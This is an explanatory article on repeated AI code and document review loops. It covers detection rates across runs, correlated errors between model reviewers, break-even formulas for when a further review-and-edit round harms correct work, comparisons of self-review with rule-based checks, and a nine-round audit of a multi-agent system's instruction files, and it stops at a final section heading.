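In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured how often OpenAI's o3 found a bug he had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. During login, the code could free the memory that held a user's record and then use that memory again. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, asked it to look for this type of bug, and told it to report nothing rather than risk a false report. Over 100 runs, o3 found the bug in 8 and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false reports (the published figures add up to 102).

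With p = 0.08, a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection requires 0.92^k ≤ 0.05, so

k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.92) = 35.9

and the user needs 36 runs. Those runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones. The answer is also less precise than it looks. Eight detections in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 per cent, which would require between roughly 20 and 85 runs.

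| Reviewer and amount of code | Detections in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 99 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 299 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | Unknown |

Sonnet 3.5's result doesn't prove that the bug was a blind spot. A reviewer with a 3 per cent chance of finding the bug in each review would miss it 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

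Giving o3 more code at once made the bug much harder to find. The smaller input was about 27,000 tokens, so 36 runs would use roughly one million. The larger was about 100,000 tokens, so 299 runs would use 30 million. If these rates are right, a user could split the code into 20 pieces, review each one 36 times, and still use fewer tokens. But the 1 per cent rate for the larger input comes from a single detection, so the saving could be much smaller. In the reports from the larger input, Heelan also found a second, similar bug that he hadn't known about, which is the one in his title.

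These models are all old now, and current ones may need far fewer runs. To estimate p for unknown defects, a user would have to plant similar defects, which are usually easier to find than the unknown ones.

### Merging several reviews into one

When reports differ, a user can combine them before anyone edits the work. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 proposed changes to popular Python projects, with an answer key built from the issues human reviewers had raised. When one model was run five times, only 27 known issues appeared every time. The researchers then ran a review tool up to ten times on each change and had the model merge the reports, leaving out comments it judged wrong.

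With Gemini 2.5 Flash, merging ten reviews raised recall from 13.9 to 30.4 per cent and F1 from 15.3 to 21.9 per cent. These figures imply that precision barely changed, from 16.9 to about 17.1 per cent. Precision fell in Song's pooled pairs of reviews, and the filtering during the ten-review merge probably explains much of the difference. Still, about five in six of the merged comments matched no known issue, though some may have described real problems that the human reviewers missed.

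Most of the gain came from the first five reviews. Merging five reviews from Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an F1 of 20.5 per cent and cost about a third less than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 19.4 per cent. Merging five reviews from Pro gave 23.8 per cent.

Another result from Zeng and colleagues suggests that when there are many defects, it may be better to fix some between reviews than to merge several reviews of the unchanged work. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38 per cent of the known issues in changes that had one, 24 per cent in changes that had two, and 12 per cent in changes that had four, which is about 0.4 to 0.5 issues per change in each case. If a reviewer tends to stop after reporting a few problems, fixing those may make the next review more likely to find the others. But changes with more issues may also be larger and harder to review, so this explanation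 is uncertain.

### Misses that the same prompt will not cure

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* tested whether models miss defects they know how to recognise. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, wrote code for ten tasks in which a common mistake causes failures in production. The models then reviewed their own code, over 3,000 trials in all. They caught the problem 13 per cent of the time when asked for a general review, and every time when asked directly about the situation in which the code would fail.

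One task was to review a function that retries a failed request to another service after one second, then two, then four. If the service goes down briefly, thousands of clients may retry at the same moments and overload it. Adding a random delay prevents this. In open review, Opus 4.6 raised the problem 4 per cent of the time and Codex 5.3 raised it 63 per cent of the time. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once, all five models explained the failure and recommended random delays.

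Another task involved a program that runs scheduled jobs. If a company runs two copies of it, each job runs twice, and customers may pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this in open review, and the fifth did so 8 per cent of the time. In a third task, exporting a database table, the code loaded the whole table into memory, but a review incorrectly praised it for avoiding this.

Repetition would help with some of these misses. A 95 per cent chance of detection takes four runs if each run has a 63 per cent chance of finding the defect, and 74 runs if each has a 4 per cent chance. If the trials were spread evenly, each model had at most 60 on each task, so a score of zero is still consistent with a detection rate as high as about 5 per cent. At that rate, another run with the same prompt would be a poor use of money, even though the model could occasionally find the defect.

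The score of 100 per cent is also little evidence that the model would think to look for the failure, because a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients already contains the hard part of the discovery. It tests whether the model can explain the failure. A direct question may also produce false alarms. In Jin and Chen's experiment, some prompts made models reject far more correct code, so a fair test would ask the same questions about code that already has random delays. One author ran this test on ten tasks chosen for their subtle bugs, and the model reviewed the code in the same session in which it wrote it.

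Still, the results suggest an easy improvement. Before the first round, a user can list the conditions the work has to handle, such as heavy load, two copies running at once or a very large file, and ask about each one in a separate session. The user doesn't need to know which defects are present but does have to think of the conditions, and problems outside the list remain as hard to find as before.

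### Another run, another prompt or another model

Most direct measurements of how far reviewers share their misses come from studies of model judges, which choose between answers or grade them, and don't search for defects. A common way to express the result is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

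k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391).

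*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a better figure of 3.51 for ten judges. It also reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of a Qwen model whose training differed only in its random starting point. Running the same model again changes even less than retraining it, so the errors of two such runs are probably at least as strongly correlated.

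The usefulness of a second defect review depends on how often both reviewers miss the same defect. If each misses half of the defects and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss 0.25 + 0.25ρ of them. If their misses were independent, the second reviewer would find half of the defects the first missed. At a correlation of 0.24 it would find 38 per cent, and at 0.375 it would find 31 per cent. If the judges' correlations carry over to defect review, a different model is only a somewhat better second reviewer than the same one.

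Choosing a model from another company should help, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated across vendors, and even between language models and a different, cheaper kind of judge.

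Rewording a prompt seems to help little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that differences in prompt style did not explain which judges shared errors. Changing what the prompt asks for helps more, as it did with the retry function. When Semgrep ran Claude Code's built-in security review command on three whole applications, the command found only one flaw, while prompts that each named one type of vulnerability had found many more. The command's designers meant it for small changes, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

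Wu and colleagues compared rerunning gpt-5-mini with switching to another model. In Pillow, one gpt-5-mini run reported 78 per cent of the places that GPT-5.5 reported, 78 per cent of those from GPT-5.6 Sol and 72 per cent of those from GPT-5.6 Luna. Two gpt-5-mini runs overlapped by 79 per cent, so switching models added little more than running the same one again. Ten gpt-5-mini runs covered 97 to 99 per cent of what each of the other models reported. A GPT-5.5 run cost about $900, against $161 for gpt-5-mini. But every model judged the same preselected places, which limited how much their reports could differ.

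The reviewers had more freedom in a second comparison, on an old version of the security library wolfSSL with 64 vulnerabilities that its developers disclosed later. The system with gpt-5-mini found 33. Running it with another company's model, Kimi K2.5, brought the total to 35. Three other review systems, which used other models and their own search methods, brought it to 43. Those eight additional finds could have come from the different search methods, the different models or simply more reviewers, but they suggest varying the search method as well as the model. No system found the other 21, four of which were in files that none of the systems could parse.

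## Experiments in which models review and then edit

An unnecessary review only wastes money if nobody edits the work between rounds. In most loops, however, a model also edits the work based on the findings, and a false finding can lead it to break something that worked. Whether another round is worth running then depends on how often it repairs faulty items, how often it damages correct ones, and how many items are already correct.

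### Looking for bugs in programs that work

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates over repeated rounds of review and editing. They took contestants' C++ programs from a public collection, 40 for each of 20 programming-competition problems. Some were correct and some faulty, and the typical program had about 40 lines. Each problem had about 23 hidden tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looked for bugs in each program and edited it. The next round started with the edited program and no record of earlier rounds.

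The researchers compared two ways of editing. In one, the model wrote out the whole corrected program. In the other, it first wrote a few sentences on what the program did and whether it looked correct, then named the single most important bug, if any, and gave the lines to find and their replacements. The prompt for these single edits stated that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and allowed the answer "None".

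In runs that began with correct programs, with the temperature at zero so that the model always gave the same answer to the same program, Qwen's single edits had a damage rate of 0.424 per round and a repair rate of 0.041. Both models consistently claimed to find bugs in bug-free programs. Wang-Lin and colleagues chart how the runs ended but don't give an overall rate of false alarms. The damage rate sets a minimum, though. A correct program can only break if the model edits it, so Qwen must have edited correct programs in at least 42 per cent of rounds.

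The models received neither the problem statement nor any test results, so they had to guess what each program was for. This made the task harder than most real reviews. A reviewer that knows the requirements should raise fewer false alarms and recognise more real faults.

### When another round makes the work worse

Let c be the share of items that are correct, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. After one more round, the share is

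c′ = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)r

The first term counts correct items that survive the round, and the second counts faulty items that it repairs. The share stays the same when the round breaks as many items as it repairs, that is, when c × d = (1 − c) × r. Solving for c gives

c = r / (r + d)

If the current share is below this break-even value, another round raises it. If the share is above it, another round lowers it.

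Good work is hard to improve by review and editing. If c is the share of items already correct, a round helps only when the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate, r/d, is greater than c/(1 − c). When half of the items are correct, the repair rate only has to exceed the damage rate. At 90 per cent correct it has to be more than 9 times as high, and at 99 per cent more than 99 times. For GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, it had to be more than 21 times as high.

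The rule also applies to the individual statements in a long document. Suppose a report makes 500 statements, 20 of them wrong, and a round of review corrects half of the wrong ones but introduces errors into 2 per cent of the right ones. The round fixes 10 statements and spoils 9.6, so the number of errors barely changes.

With Qwen's figures, the break-even value is 0.041/0.465, or about 9 per cent. If half the programs were correct at the start and these rates held, 31 per cent would be correct after one round, 21 per cent after two and 15 per cent after three. The table gives the rates and break-even values for all the settings at temperature zero.

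| Model and type of edit | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, single edits | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
| Qwen, single edits | Faulty | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| Qwen, whole program | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
| Qwen, whole program | Faulty | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |
| Gemini, single edits | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Gemini, single edits | Faulty | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
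| Gemini, whole program | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini, whole program | Faulty | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

Each rate covers all the rounds of a run, so a program that began correct can still contribute to the repair rate after the model breaks it. Qwen's repair rate of 0.041 therefore measures how often it fixed code that it had broken. Its rate for programs that were faulty from the start was ten times lower. Gemini did much better when it rewrote whole programs that began faulty, and this was the only setting in which repair outpaced damage. The same model can have very different break-even values depending on how it edits and whether the programs were correct at the start.

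The rates were lower at a temperature of 0.7. When Gemini rewrote whole programs that began correct, its damage rate was 0.015, down from 0.165 at temperature zero. But the runs at 0.7 lasted up to 100 rounds, while those at temperature zero stopped as soon as a program repeated an earlier version. The averages at 0.7 probably include many late rounds in which little changed, so they don't show that random sampling makes editing safer.

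The formula is more reliable for judging the next round than for predicting where a loop will end. The long-run prediction assumes that every correct item has the same chance of being broken in each round. At temperature zero that is false, because if the model leaves a program alone once, it will leave it alone in every later round. Some correct programs are therefore never broken, and the final share of correct programs can be well above r/(r + d).

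### Edits that undo each other

Many of the runs never settled on one version. In one example, the program multiplied a number by l − k + 1, where l and k marked positions in a text. Gemini removed the "+ 1" in one round and restored it in the next. Each time, it explained the change by criticising the version that was not in the program at the time.

Some cycles contained both correct and incorrect versions, so whether the user got a working program depended on when the loop stopped. Ending the loop when an earlier version reappears would save money, but choosing between the versions requires a test or someone who knows what the program should do.

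Single edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-program rewrites. To check whether the written explanation was the cause, Wang-Lin and colleagues also had Gemini explain its reasoning before rewriting the whole program. The comparison suggested that the single edits were responsible. The researchers suggest that rewriting everything lets a model keep the logic consistent, while a single edit often needs another to compensate for it. They also suspect that a model tends to recognize only one correct way to write a program and mistakes other correct ways for faulty ones. They did not test either idea directly.

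A program could also stop changing even though the model hadn't accepted it. Sometimes the model reported a bug and then replaced the code with an identical copy, or asked to replace lines that weren't in the program. A stopping rule that only checks whether the text has changed would count both cases as reviews that found no bugs. The software that runs the loop should record a failed edit separately from an answer of "None".

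The researchers also found a direction in Qwen's activations (the numbers its layers compute) that affects how readily it edits. They asked the model whether each program had a bug and kept the programs for which it gave yes or no a probability above 90 per cent. They averaged the activations separately for the "yes" and "no" programs and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model works is called steering.

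Steering Qwen away from "buggy" with a strength of 0.5 stopped it from making any edits, so it broke no correct programs but also repaired no faulty ones. Steering it toward "buggy" produced slightly more rounds of edits, but many runs then ended because Qwen tried to replace code that did not exist. In a smaller demonstration, steering away from "buggy" made Qwen accept a program that printed "Hello, Word!", and steering toward it made Qwen object to a correct program for using a "deprecated namespace".

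The two groups reflected Qwen's judgments of the programs, which were often wrong. The direction therefore controls how readily the model judges code to be faulty, but doesn't make it better at telling good code from bad. Merely prompting a reviewer to be stricter or more lenient probably has a similar limit. A more lenient reviewer does less damage but also makes fewer repairs, and the break-even share rises only if damage falls by a larger proportion than repairs do.

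### Damage from correct instructions

A model can also damage a document while carrying out a sensible instruction. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models editing tasks that came in reversible pairs. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merged the files back in date order. A model that made no mistakes would restore the original. They ran ten such pairs in a row on real documents from 52 fields and used a program written for each field to score how much of the original remained.

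| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

Scores fell smoothly on average but unevenly for individual documents. Most pairs of edits left a document almost intact, but a few did serious harm. Losses of at least ten points in a single pair accounted for about 80 per cent of all the damage. A user who checked two or three rounds and found nothing wrong could easily have missed a seriously harmful one.

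In these tasks, unlike in a review loop, the models had to reorganise whole documents, couldn't leave them unchanged, and never had to look for faults. Since the originals counted as correct, there was nothing to repair, and the experiment measured only damage. Most edits after a review are much smaller, so the loss per round is probably smaller too. 17 of the 19 models left Python files almost undamaged, which suggests that false findings are a bigger danger to code than careless editing.

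The damage was worse in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91 per cent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60 per cent in documents of about 10,000. Rewriting the whole text was safer for Wang-Lin's 40-line programs, but it could easily be riskier for a long report. Letting GPT 5.4 edit files and run code, instead of writing out the full text, lowered its final score in this test from 71.5 to 68.3.

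With the strongest models, most of the damage came from altered content rather than deletions. A reviewer with a fresh context can't notice that an amount in a ledger has changed if the new amount looks plausible. A program that compares each version with the last would show the change.

### Self-review compared with fixed rules

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of a model's own criticism with outside checks. Models translated problems from ordinary language into formal specifications, which a solver used to work out the answers. A specification can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem. Of 1,495 wrong first attempts, 1,230 ran without errors.

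In the self-review condition, the model read the problem and its own specification, listed any errors, and then rewrote the specification in a second call. If the specification didn't run, the model worked from the solver's error message instead. In the other condition, a rule-based program looked for errors by checking the form of the specification, running extra tests with the solver, and comparing details such as the number of objects with the problem statement. The same model then repaired the specification. The system kept the new version only if it still ran and the program found less wrong with it than before.

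In one of their scheduling problems, the specification required drivers to cover work items 1 to 24, but the data had no item 24, so the solver reported that no solution existed. In self-review, the model identified a harmless placeholder value in the data as the fault, and its rewrite still had no solution. The rule-based program removed one block of requirements at a time until the problem became solvable, which traced the fault to the coverage requirement. The model then corrected that requirement.

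On planning problems, one round of self-review broke 254 correct specifications and fixed 159 faulty ones, while the rule-based method broke 12 and fixed 104. These figures cover 2,400 attempts at 300 problems, because two of the four models attempted each problem three times and the other two attempted each once. In 58 of the problems, template errors made the text contradict the answer key, and no method solved any of them. The table excludes these problems, and its self-review rates are calculated from the published counts.

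| Model | Correct before | Repaired | Damaged | Break-even share | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 14 of 68 | 12 of 174 | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 2 of 3 | 31 of 239 | 84% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76% | 123 of 175 | 126 of 551 | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 20 of 589 | 85 of 137 | 5% | 10% |

Sonnet repaired two of its three faulty specifications, but its accuracy fell the most because it also started with 239 correct ones that it could damage. Gemma repaired 70 per cent of its faulty specifications but began almost exactly at its break-even share, so its accuracy barely changed. All four models were told what the specification was supposed to do, unlike those in the C++ experiment, but self-review still broke 23 per cent of the correct specifications.

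This is probably because self-review reported errors in nearly everything. Vaccarino and colleagues checked 5,020 specifications of logic problems by Haiku and Sonnet. Self-review reported errors in all of the faulty specifications and in 90.6 per cent of the correct ones. The rules also raised many false alarms, flagging 42.6 per cent of the correct specifications along with 95.3 per cent of the faulty ones. But the acceptance check then rejected 94.6 per cent of the rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

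Adding the same acceptance check to self-review improved accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, though on planning problems it halved Sonnet's loss, from 9.7 points to 4.7. The check can reject a bad edit but can't locate the real fault. When both methods used the check, the rules still outperformed self-review by an average of 7.1 points.

Self-review did help with constraint problems such as scheduling, raising average accuracy from about 32 to 45 per cent. Much of that gain didn't depend on the model's own criticism. Many of the faulty specifications failed to run, and repairing them using only the solver's error messages brought accuracy to 42 per cent. The full rule-based method reached 54 per cent.

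The rules can also miss errors. In one logic problem, there were six types of wild turkey, and Tom was a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he had to be the sixth. The specification included the fact that each type was a wild turkey but omitted the fact that every wild turkey belonged to one of the six types. It ran without errors, no rule flagged the omission, and the system answered "uncertain". Someone also has to develop a separate set of rules for each kind of specification, based on past failures.

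### Repair loops that use test results

Models can also repair code using feedback from tests and compilers, and many coding tools limit such loops to three or five attempts. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) examined whether that is enough. They ran four published tools and a simple chat loop with three inexpensive models, and recorded the share of tasks completed after each of up to ten repair steps. They ran one of the tools, OpenCodeInterpreter, both with and without the tests in its first prompt.

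The next table shows the average growth in the number of completed tasks at each step, relative to the step before. The last column gives the share of the ten-step improvement achieved by step three, estimated by compounding these averages.

| Tool and task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Share of gain by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 77% |
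| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 67% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 91% |
| The same, without tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 97% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three to four steps bring most of the achievable improvement. That is a fair summary of the table, although stopping after three steps would have lost about a quarter of the gain in the simple chat loop and a third in INTERVENOR. INTERVENOR's total gain was small, so that third amounts to few tasks.

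The very large first gain without tests is weak evidence of how well the model repairs code. The first prompt left out the tests that the code had to pass, and the model saw their results only after its code failed. Much of the apparent benefit of another round came from giving the model information it should have had at the start, which is also Huang and colleagues' objection to Self-Refine.

These curves can't show how many rounds an ordinary review needs. A task leaves the loop as soon as its result passes the checks, so no later edit can break it. The damage rate is therefore zero by design, and the break-even share is 100 per cent. An extra step can cost money but can't lower the score. In a loop without tests, the third or fourth round may already be making the result worse.

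Even with no damage, the curves levelled off at different heights for different tools. The model evidently could not repair some failures with the feedback it received, and most of the later steps went to those. In code translation, Qwen3.5 began with about 30 per cent of tasks complete and Gemma 4 with about 85, but both levelled off at roughly the same point. The tool's design and the kind of feedback it gave seemed to affect the curve more than the choice of model did. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

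### Five clean passes for a proof

A written mathematical proof has no test suite, so a loop that writes proofs needs a reviewer unless it translates them into a language that a computer can check. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop in which the same model wrote and reviewed proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

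The model first drafts a proof and improves it once. A verifier, the same model with a different prompt, then checks the proof step by step and reports problems without trying to fix them. An optional step removes mistaken findings from the report. The model then revises the proof. It may reject a finding, but it should then reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. It sends the revised proof back to the verifier.

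The verifier sorts problems into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error is a false statement or logical fallacy that breaks the chain of reasoning, such as a wrong calculation. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. When the verifier finds a gap, it treats the conclusion as true and continues checking. When it finds a critical error, it skips every later step that depends on the error and checks the rest.

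The verifier will normally report a second error further down the same argument only after the model has repaired the first. The count of findings in a later round can therefore include old defects that earlier rounds never examined, even if the verifier reads everything else perfectly.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes all five of the verifier's checks. If each check had a 50 per cent chance of catching a given error, all five would miss it only 3 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance, they would all miss it 59 per cent of the time, and an error that the model can't recognise would always get through. These figures assume that the checks are independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers more alike, so five passes were probably weaker evidence than five independent ones.

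If the verifier wrongly failed a sound proof one time in five, that proof would pass all five checks only 33 per cent of the time. Huang and Yang report that the verifier sometimes objected to steps that mathematicians would accept. They also say that it rarely missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. These are impressions from long use, as Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates.

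The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The paper reports this as 85.7 per cent, although five of six is 83.3. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, scored the three models at 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent respectively when each wrote 32 solutions and chose its best. All three versions of the system failed on the sixth problem. The attempt with Gemini relied on a false claim about where the tiles in the problem could lie.

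MathArena also ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. It scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the model alone, and would have placed third among 434 human participants. This is stronger evidence than the olympiad result because other people ran the test, on problems that appeared after the code did. But neither test shows how much the five-pass rule contributed, because neither included a run without the rule to see whether more faulty proofs got through. The system also gave the model more time to think, let it revise its proofs, and could start again after a failure.

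## A nine-round audit of one system's instructions

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, by Elias Calboreanu, lists the defects found in each round of a review loop, which few people who run such loops publish. It is also the source of the severity scale and the small test of four models in earlier sections. Over about five weeks in April and May 2026, Claude sub-agents (separate sessions that a main agent starts) checked the written instructions of a working system nine times, with repairs after each round. They found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 new defects in successive rounds, 51 in all.

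### The system and the checklist

*Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that works through a list of software tasks in the issue tracker Jira. It has seven parts, called lanes, each a Claude agent with its own instruction file. Lane 1 keeps the system's own task list in sync with Jira, Lane 2 looks for problems in the code, Lane 3 removes duplicate tasks and chooses how to fix the rest, and Lane 4 changes the code. Lane 5 watches for breakdowns, Lane 6 tests the changes and reports to Jira, and Lane 7 checks whether reference documents still match the code.

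The seven instruction files total 6,907 lines. An eighth file of 245 lines sets shared rules, such as which lanes may open a ticket, and brings the total to 7,152. The lanes pass work to one another in data files, so a change to one lane's instructions can make three or four other documents wrong.

Each round used fresh sessions with no record of earlier ones. The sub-agents read every file from top to bottom with a checklist of seven questions:

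1. Do version numbers agree within and between files?
2. Do the lanes use the same names and formats for the data they exchange?
3. Does each lane keep to its permissions in Jira?
4. Do ticket labels follow the shared rules?
5. Does every document count seven lanes?
6. Do the stated schedules match?
7. Does any file contradict itself?

The sub-agents gave a line number for each finding, and a text search confirmed each repair. In the first two rounds, a sub-agent read one file per call. Later calls included several files side by side, and from round six each call included all eight. The table shows this change and how Calboreanu sorted the defects by type.

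| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files per call | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | |
| Outdated Jira references | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Version numbers that disagree | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Misleading text | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Lane 7 left out | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
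| Labels and shared rules | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Data formats that don't match between lanes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Formulas and timings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All new defects | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 51 |

Most of the outdated Jira references arose because a redesign removed Lane 2's ability to create tickets, but other documents still described it. The seven omissions of Lane 7 have a similar cause, since that lane was added to the system on 31 March, just before the audit began.

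Calboreanu graded 14 defects low, 32 medium and five high. The five were the mismatches in data format, graded high because they can make a lane fail without an error message. He considers the one from round eight the most consequential. A field was named `priority_score` in Lane 3's instructions but `fix_priority` in Lane 4's, so Lane 4 might have had nothing to sort its work by. Each file made sense by itself, so a reviewer would have had to read both to find the mismatch. It is unknown whether the mismatch ever caused a failure, and the study did not measure whether AEGIS worked better after the 51 repairs.

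### Replaying stopping rules on the counts

Anyone with a full record of the rounds can work out where a stopping rule would have ended the audit, because the rule would not have changed the earlier rounds.

| Rule | Last round | Known defects found later | High-severity defects among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round with no high-severity find | 1 | 36 | 5 |
| Three rounds | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| First round with two or fewer finds | 4 | 14 | 4 |
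| Five rounds | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| One clean pass | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The high-severity rule stops the audit immediately, because sub-agents that read one file per call could not find mismatches between files. A rule that stops after a round with two or fewer findings ends the audit at round four, just before a round with eight.

A nitpick rule would probably have ended the audit at round six. The only defect found in that round was an outdated entry in a version history, and the severity scale rates drift in internal documents as low. Five known defects would have remained, three of them high severity.

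The removal estimate, which projects a total from the drop in finds between two rounds, also does badly. Rounds one and two found 15 and 8 defects, which gives an estimated total of 15²/(15 − 8), or about 32, but the count reached 35 in round three. Applied to rounds three and four, the estimate is 12²/(12 − 2), or 14.4 defects present when round three began. Those two rounds found 14, which should have left only 0.4 of a defect to find, but the next four rounds found 14 more.

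When biologists use the method on fish, the Michigan Department of Natural Resources' *Manual of Fisheries Survey Methods II* (2000) requires each pass to remove enough fish that measurably fewer are left to catch on the next. The audit seemed to meet that condition after two rounds. But reviewers in later rounds looked for defects in ways that those in the first two had not, so the number of defects they could find may have grown even as repairs reduced the total.

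These replays use one set of records, and another series of fresh sessions would have produced different counts. They also leave out any defect that all nine rounds missed. The zeros for the clean-pass rule are guaranteed because no round came after the ninth. But some of the defects found late may not have existed earlier, because later repairs could have created them. The severity replays also rely on a scale that Calboreanu finalised after the audit. A reviewer grading findings in round one might have rated one high, and the loop would then have continued.

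### Why the counts went up and down

Calboreanu attributes the increases in rounds three and five to wider scope and to repairs that uncovered hidden problems, though he accepts that chance could explain them. Only round three found more problems than round two, although he writes that both did; rounds two and five each found eight.

Wider scope clearly explains some of the pattern. All five mismatches in data format appeared in round four or later, once the sub-agents could compare files. Wider scope explains the increases in rounds three and five less well. Five of the 12 defects in round three were outdated Jira references or omissions of Lane 7, and the first two rounds had already found 12 defects of those types by reading one file at a time. Round five compared no more files at once than round four, but it found eight defects, up from two. Round six was the first to read all eight files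 together, and it found one defect.

A repair can raise the defect count by exposing a defect that was already there, for instance by removing an error that had distracted the reviewer from it, or by creating a new one. The paper's example is of a new defect. In round five, a repair removed a setting called `fallback_enabled` from Lane 2's file, which made an entry in a version history wrong, and the reviewer found that entry in round six. The example is uncertain because, according to the description of another round-five defect, an earlier redesign had already switched the setting off.

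Repairs probably created few of the outdated Jira references and omissions of Lane 7, because the changes that led to them came before the audit. Rounds three and five together found seven of these defects. The most likely explanation for most of the seven is that the first two rounds missed them, either by chance or because the prompt at that stage did not direct the sub-agents to them.

Chance could easily have produced the first increase. If rounds two and three had the same expected number of finds, and each find were independent, at least 12 of their 20 finds would fall in round three 25 per cent of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second increase. Under the same assumptions, at least eight of the ten finds in rounds four and five would fall in round five about 5 per cent of the time. Both percentages would be lower if the expected number of finds were falling from round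 to round, but higher if finds come in clusters, as they did in the repeated scans of Pillow.

The study can't separate these explanations, because the text, the scope and the reviewers all changed during the audit and each version of the text got only one review. Calboreanu adjusted the prompts as problems turned up, so later rounds may have been better at finding the kinds of defects he already knew about. The rounds also used a mix of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models, with one to three sub-agents per round.

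Saved versions of the files could settle part of the question. If an error found in a late round was already in the first version, no repair introduced it. Several fresh reviews of that version, half with one file per call and half with all eight, would then show whether earlier rounds missed the error by chance or because they saw too few files at once. Calboreanu did not run an all-files review at the start and lists this as a limitation. Such a review might have found the data-format mismatches immediately, in which case part of the apparent benefit of repetition came from showing the reviewer enough files.

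### The downward trend and the clean pass

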